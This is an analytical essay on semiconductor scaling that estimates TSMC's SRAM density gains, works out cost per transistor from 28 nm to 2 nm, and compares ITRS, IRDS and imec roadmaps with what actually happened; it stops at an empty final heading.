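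This kind of gain depends on the designer as well as the foundry. At the same conference, the chip-design company Synopsys showed equally dense memory on the previous generation of transistors that ran at less than half the speed. Intel's engineers have since described another, slightly less dense block on 18A in *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology*. A processor's fastest memory has shorter columns and larger cells, so a foundry's record density is only a guide to what a product will use. LaPedus reports that Intel's faster 18A cell measures 0.023 square micrometres.

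Without a smaller cell, better arrays could make N2's memory at most 25% denser, even if the supporting circuits took up no space.

The mistaken cell size was still in use after the correction. In June 2025, four months after the conference, *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* (van Gerven, 2025) compared Intel's 0.021 with 0.0175 for N2. SemiAnalysis made the opposite mistake in 2025 when it wrote that SRAM bit density was no longer increasing with new nodes. TSMC's bit cell had stopped shrinking, but the density of its arrays was still increasing.

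### A14's smaller cell

Press reports revealed in October 2026 that the bit cell in TSMC's A14 process is smaller than 0.017 square micrometres. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) described this as a reduction of nearly 20% after years in which the cell had barely changed. The previous cell measured 0.021 square micrometres, so at least 23.5% more cells fit in the same area (0.021 / 0.017 = 1.235).

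Someone who still believed the 0.0175 figure for N2 would have seen only a 3% improvement at A14 and concluded that SRAM scaling had stalled again. The error attributed to N2 a real gain that came with A14, which will enter production about three years later.

TSMC says that A14's macros are denser too, according to IT之家, but the report gives no figure. If cells fill 80% of the block, as on N2, the density would be at least 47 megabits per square millimetre, nearly 40% more than the roughly 34 megabits implied for the node before N2. N5 had the same cell as N3E and presumably a similar array density, so the gain would have taken about eight and a half years, and at that rate memory density would double every 18 years.

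WikiChip Fuse was therefore right that SRAM was no longer shrinking at its old rate, but headlines saying it had stopped shrinking altogether were wrong. The distinction makes only a modest difference to a forecast of AI hardware, because a designer who needs twice as much SRAM in 2028 as in 2020 will still have to get most of the space by making a larger chip or stacking memory on top.

### Working out the memory gain in advance

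Outsiders could have guessed that memory would shrink on TSMC's A14 process long before anyone reported the cell size. In April 2025 TSMC announced that logic density would rise by more than 20%, and Tom's Hardware listed a chip density gain of 1.2 times. Because the two gains are nearly equal, the parts of the chip that aren't logic must be shrinking nearly as fast as the logic. On N3E, where memory had stopped shrinking, logic density increased by a factor of 1.6 and chip density by a factor of 1.3.

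By April 2026 the logic figure was 1.23 times, which allows a more exact estimate. Suppose 50% of the old chip's area is logic, 30% is SRAM and 20% is analogue. Write *s* for the gain in SRAM density and *a* for the gain in analogue density. The new chip's area, as a fraction of the old, is then

0.5 ÷ 1.23 + 0.3 ÷ *s* + 0.2 ÷ *a* = 1 ÷ 1.2

If analogue circuits don't shrink, *a* is 1 and SRAM has to become 1.32 times as dense. If analogue circuits become 8% denser, SRAM has to become 1.24 times as dense, or 1.23 times if they become 9% denser.

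The calculation changes if TSMC's percentages (50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue) describe the new chip instead of the old one. The chip gain is then 0.5 × 1.23 + 0.3*s* + 0.2*a*, where *s* and *a* are the density gains for SRAM and analogue. TSMC's N3E figures suggest that it calculates the gain this way. Logic became 1.6 times as dense on that node, while SRAM and analogue hardly changed. Applying the percentages to the old chip gives a chip gain of 1.23 times, but applying them to the new chip gives 1.3, which is the figure TSMC announced. For A14, this second method requires SRAM to become 1.28 times as dense if analogue doesn't shrink, or 1.23 times if analogue density rises 8%.

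Rounding matters much more than the choice of method. The table shows the SRAM gain that A14 would need if TSMC had rounded its chip figure up or down to 1.2.

| True chip gain | Mix of old chip, analogue unchanged | Mix of old chip, analogue up 8% | Mix of new chip, analogue unchanged | Mix of new chip, analogue up 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 1.20 times | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
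| 1.25 times | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.40 |

SRAM makes up less than a third of the imaginary chip, so an error of 0.05 in the total becomes an error of about 0.17 or more in the memory figure. Rounding the logic figure has much less effect, since a true value anywhere between 1.225 and 1.235 moves the first estimate of 1.32 by only about 0.01.

Every entry in the table is above 1, so it was fairly safe to conclude that memory would become denser, but not by how much. Memory would show no gain only if TSMC had rounded up from about 1.15 and analogue circuits were shrinking as fast as logic. The second condition is unlikely, because even on N5, where TSMC made a point of improving analogue circuits, they became only 1.2 times as dense, compared with 1.84 times for logic.

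N2's memory density is now public, so it can be used to test the method. Density rose by a factor of 1.2 for logic and 1.15 for the whole chip. If the mix applies to the new chip and analogue circuits didn't shrink, SRAM density should have risen 17%. LaPedus reports a 10% gain and IEEE Spectrum reports 12%. An analogue gain of about 7% would explain the difference. Using the same 7% for A14 gives an SRAM gain of 1.24 times, almost exactly what the new cell implies. The result is sensitive to rounding, so some of that agreement is luck.

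At least one outsider made the inference about six months before the press reported the size of the cell. In a comment below the Tom's Hardware article of April 2026, a reader noticed that A14's two density figures were close and suggested that the node might be very good for SRAM. He calculated that even in the worst case, where analogue circuits improved as much as logic, memory would have to improve by 13%. TSMC's customers could presumably look up the cell's size in their design kits.

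He could not have known from either calculation that the cell itself would shrink. N2's density figures also pointed to better memory, but that gain came entirely from rearranging the array around a cell TSMC had been using since 2020.

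## The claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nanometres

The best-known claim about the cost of transistors is that it stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC had in mass production by 2012. The old, rapid fall in cost is over, but on the most plausible wafer prices, a transistor was still about a third cheaper at 7 nanometres than at 28, and it became clearly more expensive only at 3 or 2 nanometres.

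### From a blog post to a Google slide

Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a small company called MonolithIC 3D, made the claim in March 2014. In the opening of his post, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Moore's Law Has Stopped at 28nm!* (2014), he wrote that chipmakers could still double the number of transistors on a chip "but not at lower cost", and that for most applications the cost would go up. His company was promoting a way of building several layers of transistors on one chip, and the full post (Or-Bach, 2014) ends by recommending it. He had a commercial interest in the claim, because customers who can still save money by shrinking transistors have less need for extra layers.

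Or-Bach took all his cost data from others: charts from GlobalFoundries on the cost of lithography, from Nvidia on wafer prices and from the equipment maker ASML, and a table by Handel Jones of the market research firm IBS. In *Feature dimension reduction slowdown* (2012), Jones had already predicted that a logic gate, a small group of transistors that performs one operation, would probably cost more at 20 nanometres than at 28. Foundries had not yet started production at 20 nanometres when he made this prediction.

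Or-Bach also pointed to on-chip memory. He cited a chart on which it became only about 1.1 times denser while logic became 4 times denser, and an estimate that memory filled 65% of an average chip. Analogue and input-output circuits took up more than 10%. If those circuits don't shrink, a chip moved from 28 to 16 or 14 nanometres takes up 0.65 ÷ 1.1 + 0.25 ÷ 4 + 0.10, or 75%, of its old area. It would then cost more if the wafer price rose by more than a third.

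The claim was too pessimistic for graphics chips. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre chip had 8 billion transistors in 601 square millimetres. Its first large chip on TSMC's 16-nanometre process had 15.3 billion in 610 square millimetres, nearly twice the density.

Or-Bach and his colleagues later announced several confirmations, but these weren't all independent. Sekar (2016), in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, relied on another IBS table. Kelvin Low, a marketing director at Samsung, was a better witness. Or-Bach quotes him in *Moore's Law to keep on 28nm* as saying that the cost per transistor had increased at 14 nanometres. Samsung sold 14-nanometre wafers, so the admission didn't help it sell its own product, although Low was also recommending a different kind of 28-nanometre process as an alternative.

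The claim reached a wider audience after the IEDM conference of December 2023, where Milind Shah of Google taught part of a short course. According to his slide, transistor cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". The slide gave the old rate as 0.7, meaning each generation used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his chart as showing the cost of 100 million gates relative to the cost at 28 nanometres, with a line that is flat or rising.

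Or-Bach publicised the slide in a trade-magazine article that presented it as validation of his 2014 post. Tom's Hardware then picked up the story, as did Sims in *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*. None of these articles names the source of Shah's numbers. Shah runs chip packaging for Google's consumer devices, and the abstract of his course, *Low Power SOC Design trends/3D Integration/Packaging for Mobile Applications*, is about combining small chips in one package. He may have seen Google's wafer quotes, but his chart gives only relative costs and no source, so readers can't tell whether he used them.

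Shah's flat line also supports only half of the 2014 claim, since Or-Bach had expected most chips to become more expensive. If the chart isn't adjusted for inflation, a flat line from 2012 to 2023 means a fall of about a quarter in real terms.

### Working out the cost per transistor

The cost per transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the total number of transistors on its working chips. The calculation below assumes that a wafer holds 600 chips of 100 square millimetres and that 80% of them work at every node. At 5 nanometres, 480 working chips with 9.8 billion transistors each have 4,704 billion transistors in total. If the wafer costs $15,000, a billion transistors cost $3.19.

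| Node | Wafer price | Basis of price | Millions of transistors per mm² | Basis of density | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | assumed | 13 | official, Nvidia chip | $4.80 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | assumed | 66 | official, Nvidia chip | $3.20 |
| 5 nm | $15,000 | leaked | 98 | official, Nvidia chip | $3.20 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | leaked | 127 | estimated | $3.30 |
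| 2 nm | $30,000 | leaked | 147 | estimated | $4.30 |

None of the prices is official. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's report that a 2-nanometre wafer will cost over $30,000, about twice as much as a 5-nanometre one. TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025) puts 3-nanometre wafers at around $20,000. The prices for 28 and 7 nanometres are assumed round numbers, which are less reliable than the leaked prices. They are consistent with Sims's citation of an estimate by the newspaper DigiTimes that TSMC's wafer price doubled between 28 and 10 nanometres.

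The first three densities come from the transistor counts and areas of large Nvidia chips. The last two are the 5-nanometre figure multiplied by the gains TSMC gives for a whole chip, 1.3 times for N3E and another 1.15 times for N2.

On these figures, the cost fell by a third between 28 and 7 nanometres, or about 7% a year. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021), an economist's study of chip prices and costs, puts the earlier decline at 20 to 30% a year. The cost stayed level from 7 to 3 nanometres and rose by 30% at 2. These figures fit Or-Bach's date less well than Jensen Huang's remark in 2022 that the curve "turned down" at around 7 nanometres.

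### Changing the assumptions

The drop in cost per transistor between 28 and 7 nanometres holds under most reasonable changes to the assumptions. It disappears only if a 28-nanometre wafer cost less than about $2,000, or if yields were very different, such as 90% at 28 nanometres and under 60% at 7. The assumed $3,000 may well be too low, because it is closer to the price of a mature process than a new one. Flamm cites an Intel engineer's estimate that a wafer cost Intel $2,500 to $4,000 to make at 130 nanometres, and Intel's own index puts the cost at 32 nanometres at 1.64 times that, or at least $4,100. If TSMC's 28-nanometre wafers first sold for $5,000, the cost per transistor fell by 60% between 28 and 7 nanometres.

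The later steps depend heavily on the price of a 3-nanometre wafer. TrendForce reports both the $20,000 figure and a claim from supply-chain sources that these wafers already sell for $25,000 to $27,000. The result also depends on whether a customer's chip shrinks like pure logic or like TSMC's mixed chip, which includes memory and analogue circuits.

| Change of node | 3 nm at $20,000, mixed chip | 3 nm at $20,000, logic only | 3 nm at $26,000, mixed chip | 3 nm at $26,000, logic only |
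|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 nm | +3% | −17% | +33% | +8% |
| 3 to 2 nm | +30% | +25% | 0% | −4% |
| 5 to 2 nm | +34% | +4% | +34% | +4% |

A transistor costs more at 2 nanometres than at 5, whichever 3-nanometre price is right. PhoneArena took the higher price as good news because it would mean that moving from 3 to 2 nanometres need not make transistors more expensive, but in that case the increase would already have come at 3 nanometres.

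That rise is small for pure logic, and it would reverse at the 2-nanometre price of about $25,000 that people had expected TSMC to charge before the report of $30,000. A logic transistor would then be 13% cheaper at 2 nanometres than at 5, though a transistor on the mixed chip would still be 11% more expensive.

Yield can't plausibly reverse the result for the mixed chip. To cancel a 34% increase, the yield at 2 nanometres would have to be 1.34 times the yield at 5 nanometres, which is impossible if more than 75% of 5-nanometre chips work. TSMC has been making 5-nanometre chips since 2020, so the yield on a chip of only 100 square millimetres is probably well above 75%.

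The 3-nanometre process looks better when judged by the densities of actual products. Nvidia's Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, on chips of about the same size. If a Blackwell wafer costs $15,000 and a Rubin wafer costs $20,000, each transistor is 17% cheaper on Rubin. If a Rubin wafer costs $26,000, each transistor is 8% more expensive. Part of the increase in density also came from Nvidia's designers rather than from the manufacturing process.

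A commercial model published in April 2026 shows a similar trend. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 in a large AI chip on TSMC's N5 and roughly $11 on A16, with little change before N2. He is more confident of the direction than of the amounts. His N5 figure is higher than the one calculated above, probably because large chips have lower yields. If 45% of chips work instead of 80%, the calculation above gives $5.70 at 5 nanometres and $7.60 at 2. Reaching $11 on A16 would require a much more expensive wafer or a lower yield. Bajarin sells the full model to investors, and TechInsights does the same with the model behind *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), so the public can compare the results but not the inputs.

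### Checking the prices against TSMC's accounts

TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists operating income of NT$1,936 billion for 2025 and an operating margin of 50.8%. Dividing the income by the margin gives revenue of about NT$3,811 billion, or $122.5 billion. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers, so its revenue per wafer was about $8,150, compared with about $6,970 in 2024 by the same calculation.

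That 17% increase doesn't mean TSMC raised its prices by 17%. The average goes up whenever customers buy more of the newest wafers, even if every price stays the same. It also includes income from packaging and other services, which Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* estimates at around 15% of revenue.

The accounts are more useful as a test of the assumed and leaked prices. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue was about $33.7 billion, of which wafers brought in perhaps $28.7 billion. The company reports that 3-nanometre wafers accounted for 28% of wafer revenue, 5-nanometre for 35%, 7-nanometre for 14% and 28-nanometre for 6%. At the prices in the first table, TSMC would have sold about 2.04 million wafers on these four nodes. It shipped 3.96 million in all, which leaves 1.92 million on other nodes, at an average price of about $2,500 per wafer.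 That average is plausible because nearly all the other nodes are older.

The four prices in the table can't all be twice the true ones, because at half these prices the four nodes alone would have used 4.1 million wafers, more than TSMC shipped. But the test is too coarse to settle the dispute over the 3-nanometre price. Raising that price from $20,000 to $26,000 removes only about 90,000 wafers from the total and changes the average for the other nodes by around $100.

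### What customers pay and what TSMC spends

A wafer price includes TSMC's profit, and that profit has been growing. TSMC (2025) reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025. *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* (张) reports 66.4% a year later. A wafer that costs $10,000 to make would sell for about $24,700 at the first margin and $29,800 at the second. The customer would pay 21% more for each transistor, although the wafer costs the same to make. These margins are averages for the whole company and vary with exchange rates and how full the factories are, so the example shows only how large the effect could be.

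TSMC could raise its margin partly because customers had few alternatives. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand still far exceeded supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). Earlier that year, Culpium reported that TSMC was raising prices for wafers made on its 7-nanometre and all newer nodes, apparently by 5 to 10%. TSMC told Culpium that it does not comment on pricing and that its strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". An increase like this makes transistors more expensive on nodes whose density hasn't changed. It also distorts comparisons between nodes if only one of the prices includes the increase.

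In 2022 Huang blamed higher wafer prices on equipment and longer processing, not on TSMC's profits. By 2026 that was only part of the explanation. But TSMC warned in July that early 2-nanometre wafers would earn a lower margin than older ones, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) confirms that they do. Their manufacturing cost has therefore risen more than their price.

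Spending on factories measures cost without TSMC's profit. Bajarin estimates that the equipment and buildings needed to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16, or around 1.8 times as much per wafer. N2 has about 1.5 times N5's density on the mixed chip and 1.9 times on pure logic, so the investment per transistor rose by about a fifth for the mixed chip and fell slightly for pure logic. These are one analyst's estimates and leave out materials, labour and electricity, but they suggest that profit doesn't explain all of the increase in prices.

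### Design costs and small production runs

A customer also pays to design the chip and make its masks, and wafer prices usually leave out most of that cost. Flamm cites estimates of $450,000 to $700,000 for a set of masks at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14. The website Live in the Future reports IBS's estimates of the cost of designing a whole chip as $51 million at 28 nanometres and $542 million at 5.

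These fixed costs help explain why experts who look at the same node disagree. A 5-nanometre chip with 9.8 billion transistors costs about $31 to make at the prices in the first table. The same number of 28-nanometre transistors would cost about $47. The newer node saves $16 a chip, but the design costs $491 million more, so a company would have to sell about 31 million chips before the saving paid for the design. A phone maker can sell that many, but most companies can't. For them, 28 nanometres may be the cheapest node, unless they need the speed or low power of a newer one.

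Flamm uses this difference to reconcile two charts that seem to conflict. A GlobalFoundries chart shows the foundry's manufacturing costs, and the other shows the cost of a logic gate rising below 28 nanometres. He thinks the second probably includes the customer's design and mask costs. He also warns that such charts rarely include the assumptions about products and volumes behind them. Estimates of design costs also vary widely. Flamm cites a figure from the research firm Gartner of $170 million at 32 or 28 nanometres, over three times IBS's.

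Customers' decisions are better evidence than most of the charts, because a wrong decision would have cost them money. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node for graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres for about five years, until 2016. According to a reader's comment below the Tom's Hardware article on Shah, Eben Upton, who runs the small-computer maker Raspberry Pi, called 28 nanometres the "value node" in 2019 and expected its cost per transistor to remain the lowest.

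### Evidence that costs kept falling

Intel published the strongest evidence against this claim. In *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, Or-Bach (2015) noted that an Intel chart showed costs falling faster at 14 and 10 nanometres, and asked whom to believe. Flamm later found that Intel's charts did not agree with each other. He measured the points on two of them and found that the cost per transistor fell by 89% between the 90- and 22-nanometre nodes on a chart shown to investors in 2012, but by 74% on one from 2015. By showing a smaller earlier decline, the later chart made recent progress look like an acceleration.

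Flamm thinks Intel changed its definition, replacing the density of actual processors with a theoretical figure that ignores the space needed for wiring. In the 2015 chart, Intel also assumed that 10-nanometre chips would arrive in 2017, which implied that costs would fall 21% a year. When Flamm kept Intel's cost forecast but used the actual date of late 2019, the annual decline shrank to 9.7%.

Economists have also tried to measure chip prices directly. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s but by only 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. This slowdown is unreliable evidence of a stall, because the index tracks the price of the same chip over time, and that method had stopped working by then. NBER's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) explains that until about 2003 Intel cut the list price of a processor when faster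 ones came out, but by 2006 it usually left the old price unchanged.

Suppose Intel sells a processor for $300 this year and next, and next year also launches one that is 50% faster at the same price. A price index that follows only the first processor shows no change, but a buyer of the new one pays a third less per unit of performance.

*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) uses a hedonic index, which estimates the price of a chip of a given quality. The paper measures quality by performance on standard test programs and uses only prices from each chip's first year on sale. Its index fell 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year.

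Flamm disputes this result, arguing that the model should also include features such as the number of processing cores and the amount of memory, because they affect what a chip costs to make. He reports that two other economists, Sawyer and So, found a much smaller price decline when they added such features. His own price index fell only 3.5% a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. Byrne and colleagues had suggested that Intel might be giving buyers of older chips growing discounts that don't appear in its price lists. Flamm compared list prices with those of internet retailers for 163 processors and found no sign of growing discounts after 2006, though his retail data end in 2010.

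Flamm's objection to relying on test scores alone is convincing, but his index includes older chips whose list prices had nearly stopped moving, so it may understate the price decline for the same reason the official index does. The true rate was probably between 3.5% and 42%, a range too wide to be very useful.

Neither index could test Or-Bach's claim, even if it were perfect. Both measure the prices of Intel's processors, which include Intel's profit, and Intel was trying to increase that profit after 2010. They also end in 2013 or 2014, before most of the nodes the claim covers existed. Flamm reproduces an index of foundry wafer prices, which is closer to the subject. Adjusted for quality, those prices fell 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010, but the series ends there.

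### Which cost claims outsiders can settle

Public data are enough to show that the cost per transistor is no longer falling at its old rate. If each generation still cut that cost by 30%, a 2-nanometre wafer would have to sell for about $11,000 on the mixed-chip measure, or $14,000 on pure logic. Either price would be lower than that of a 5-nanometre wafer, and little more than half the lowest price reported for 2 nanometres. That gap is too large to be explained by any plausible error in the leaked prices.

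A 2-nanometre transistor probably costs TSMC's customers more than a 5-nanometre one. This is less certain, because it depends on leaked prices, and a company whose chip is nearly all logic might see no increase. The claim that 28 nanometres was the cheapest node is probably wrong for products that sell in tens of millions and may be right for those that sell in smaller numbers. Outsiders can only estimate what TSMC spends on a transistor, because the company does not report its costs or margins by node.

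A large customer has its biggest advantage over the public on the step from 3 to 2 nanometres. Public estimates of the change in cost per transistor range from a 4% fall to a 30% rise, even assuming a 2-nanometre wafer price of $30,000 and equal yields. A company that has wafer quotes for both processes and test results for its own chips could narrow that range to a few percentage points.

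## Industry roadmaps compared with what happened

Outsiders can compare what an executive says about the 2030s with industry roadmaps, which are public forecasts by experts from chipmakers, toolmakers and research institutes. Since 2015, the roadmaps' dates about two years ahead have been roughly right, while dates four or more years ahead have mostly been two to seven years too early. Density has kept rising even where the industry missed its targets for finer wires. The 2026 roadmap from the research institute imec implies that logic density will double every seven to eight years until 2038, or every ten to eleven if its dates slip as earlier ones did.

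### Who writes the roadmaps

The chip industry's trade associations in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly sponsored the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), according to its *Executive Summary* (2011). The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) describes the work as building a worldwide consensus about the next 15 years. The series began in 1992 as an American roadmap and ended with the 2015 edition. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, continued it as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

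The IRDS's *Lithography* (2020), a chapter on printing circuits, had 26 contributors from research institutes and from makers of chips, equipment and materials. According to the chapter, another IRDS team told them what dimensions future chips would need. They then reviewed public literature and polled one another on which printing methods could produce those dimensions, and when. Companies therefore contribute their employees' judgement without having to publish their confidential plans, although some of the people voting have presumably seen those plans.

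imec's roadmap is the research plan of a single institute, but most of the industry has a hand in it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Imec's Plan For Continued Scaling* reports that chip companies keep more than 500 guest engineers at imec. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all do early research there alongside the toolmakers, sometimes a decade before a technology reaches a factory. imec depends on companies paying for that research, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about future nodes.

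A roadmap is a plan as well as a forecast. A chipmaker can't print finer wires until one supplier has built the machine, another has developed the light-sensitive coating and a third can inspect the masks. The roadmap gives them a shared date to be ready by. The ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) includes in its mission both forecasting manufacturing 15 years ahead and stimulating the research needed to get there. Planners have reason to choose early dates, because a late supplier holds up everyone else. EUV lithography was on industry roadmaps from 2001, but chipmakers only began using it in volume shortly before the 2020 roadmap.

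Some numbers in a roadmap are requirements rather than predictions. The 2015 chapter called for each new node, every two to three years, to halve the area of a circuit while wafer costs rose by less than 25%. The same circuit would then cost 35 to 40% less (0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625). But on the most plausible wafer prices, the cost per transistor stayed about level over the recent nodes from 7 to 3 nanometres.

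### The forecast that shrinking would end in 2021

In July 2016 IEEE Spectrum reported that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021, according to the last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). A blog's reprint of the article, *Moore's Law* (2016), shows that this forecast referred to the physical length of the transistor's gate. Fudzilla noted that the roadmap's previous edition, released in 2014, still had transistors shrinking in its long-term forecast.

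The 2015 edition did not predict that density would stop rising. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) projects that the half-pitch of processor wires will shrink from 10 nanometres in 2021 to 6 nanometres in 2024. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, or roughly the width of a wire when wires and gaps are equally wide. The edition also includes a chart of future transistor designs, which progress from fins to horizontal nanowires, then vertical nanowires, and finally several layers of transistors.

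By 2020 the IRDS had replaced the forecast about gate length with one in which gates would shrink from 18 nanometres that year to 12 in 2028. TSMC's logic density rose by a factor of about 1.9 between N5 in 2020 and N2 in 2025, so an investor who took the 2016 headline to mean that chips would stop getting denser would have been wrong.

The distance between gates, or gate pitch, has nearly stopped falling. It is 45 nanometres on TSMC's N3 and 50 on Intel's 18A, and imec gives 48 as typical of the 2-nanometre generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. An early IRDS white paper, quoted in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, predicted that gate pitch would level off at 24 nanometres. It has levelled off, but at about twice that size.

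The 2015 roadmap was also wrong about which transistors would come next and when. Its lithography chapter listed dimensions for vertical transistors from 2021 onwards, but the IRDS had dropped these transistors from its roadmap by 2020. HPCwire reported that the 2015 authors expected gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC calls nanosheets, in about 2019. Samsung started making them in 2022 and TSMC in late 2025.

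### How the half-pitch target moved

The table shows when two editions expected processor wires to reach each half-pitch, and what has happened since.

| Half-pitch | 2015 ITRS | 2020 IRDS | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 2019 | 2022 | about 11.5 nm on TSMC's N3, end of 2022 |
| 10 nm | 2021 | 2025 | 10 to 11 nm expected on A14-class nodes, 2028 |
| 8 nm | between 2021 and 2024 | 2028 | 2033 in a later IRDS edition |
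| 6 nm | 2024 | not expected | 6 to 8 nm on imec's A3, late 2030s |

The N3 figure comes from PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon*, which gives 23 nanometres as the distance between gates. It must be the distance between wires, because the gates are about twice as far apart. Two accounts of imec's 2026 charts differ on the next node, N2. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) puts its wires 22 nanometres apart, while Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* puts them 24 to 26 nanometres apart. On either figure, the distance between wires hardly shrank from N3 to N2, if at all.

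The 2020 edition was therefore right in its forecast for 2022, but it predicted 10 nanometres at least three years too early. Its 8-nanometre target has moved from 2028 to 2033, so the target was eight years away in 2020 and is still seven years away at the end of 2026.

High-NA EUV machines also came later than planned. The 2020 contributors expected them in time for chips in 2025. In *Smaller, better, faster* (2023), imec still expected chipmakers to use them in volume production in 2025 or 2026. The production version passed its acceptance test at Intel only in December 2025, and TSMC plans to start using High-NA in 2030.

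### Denser cells without finer wires

Another reason for the delay, according to later IRDS contributors, was that chipmakers had less need for finer wires. Better cell designs and advanced packaging were giving them some of the same benefits.

Designers build logic from standard cells and measure a cell's height by the number of parallel wires, or tracks, that fit across it. With wires 22 nanometres apart, a six-track cell is 132 nanometres high. If designers can manage with five tracks, the height falls to 110 nanometres and 20% more cells fit in the same area without finer wires.

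Backside power delivery is one way to remove tracks. In an ordinary chip, the power lines share the front with the signal wires. The power lines take up room in every cell, and the current may have to pass through 15 or more layers of metal to reach a transistor. Moving the power lines to the back frees that room, so designers can make the cells shorter or pack the signal wires better. TSMC expects a 7 to 10% gain in chip density from A16, which uses this method.

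Another method is to put the two types of transistor in a cell closer together, which imec's forksheet design does with a thin insulating wall. *The near-term logic technology roadmap* (imec, 2025) explains why the institute abandoned its first version. The wall was only 8 to 10 nanometres thick, and factories had to build it early, so every later etching step could wear it away. imec moved the wall to the edge of the cell, where two neighbouring cells share it and it can be about 15 nanometres thick.

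Such changes have made up for much of the missing progress in wires. The IRDS forecast that half-pitch would fall from 15 to 10 nanometres between 2020 and 2025, and gate pitch from 48 to 42. With the same number of tracks, that would have raised density by a factor of 1.7 (1.5 × 1.14). TSMC's logic density rose by a factor of 1.9 over about the same period, with coarser wires than the IRDS had forecast. The IRDS forecast probably included shorter cells too, which would put its full density forecast above 1.7.

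But density also grew more slowly than the industry's experts expected. In 2020 imec's *Five trends will shape future semiconductor technology landscape* predicted that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. Doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 6.7 between N5 and N2, but it rose by a factor of only 1.9. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, was similarly optimistic in 2022. One of its slides, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, showed existing EUV machines taking the industry to about 500 million transistors per square millimetre and High-NA machines, starting at 2 nanometres, taking it to about 1,000 million. Multiplying WikiChip Fuse's estimate for the densest N3E cells by TSMC's gain for N2 gives only about 260 million.

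### imec's roadmaps of 2022 and 2026

imec's dates have slipped at every node, and the slip grows with distance.

| Node | 2022 roadmap | May 2026 roadmap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2024 | in production since late 2025 | 1 to 2 |
| A14 | 2026 | 2028 | 2 |
| A10 | 2028 | 2030–31 | 2 to 3 |
| A7 | 2030 | 2033 | 3 |
| A5 | 2032 | 2035–36 | 3 to 4 |
| A3 | 2034 | 2038 | 4 |
| A2 | 2036 | 2041 | 5 |

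The 2022 dates for A14, A10 and A3 are estimates, which assume that imec spaced these nodes evenly between the ones whose dates were reported at the time. Most of the delay comes from imec planning a node about every two and a half years instead of every two. Between 2022 and 2026, the planned date for the A2 node moved from 2036 to 2041, which left it 15 years away instead of 14.

PC Gamer described a version from between the two, with A14 in 2027 and A7 in 2031. Mujtaba describes a second imec chart from 2026 with even later dates: A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043. He says these years mark the end of development, not the start of production. An outsider who reads "A3 in 2038" should therefore keep in mind that imec's own charts differ by at least two years.

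The dimensions have grown too. In June 2025 imec gave a cell height of 90 nanometres for A10. A year later it gave 98 nanometres, which lowers the node's density by about 8%.

### When stacked transistors will arrive

The largest change on the roadmap is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which today sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up less area. Mujtaba reports a density gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times over nanosheet transistors.

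In 2022 imec expected CFETs around 2032, at the A5 node. Its roadmap of May 2026 listed them as a candidate for A7 in 2033, and in September imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* called their introduction "most likely from A7 onwards". The article also lists two alternatives for A7: pushing nanosheets to their limits, or splitting a chip into stacked layers, each made with a different process. In November, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that commercial CFETs would have to wait for the A5 generation in 2036, which was again ten years away.

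Laboratory results support the later date. imec reported in 2026 that it had raised the share of working bottom transistors in its test structures from 45% to 85%. That is good progress for a research device, but a processor has billions of transistors and can tolerate very few failures. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) mentions a TSMC test circuit with about 1,000 CFET transistors. 快科技 reports that no company had announced a date for mass production as of late November.

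### How much density the roadmap implies

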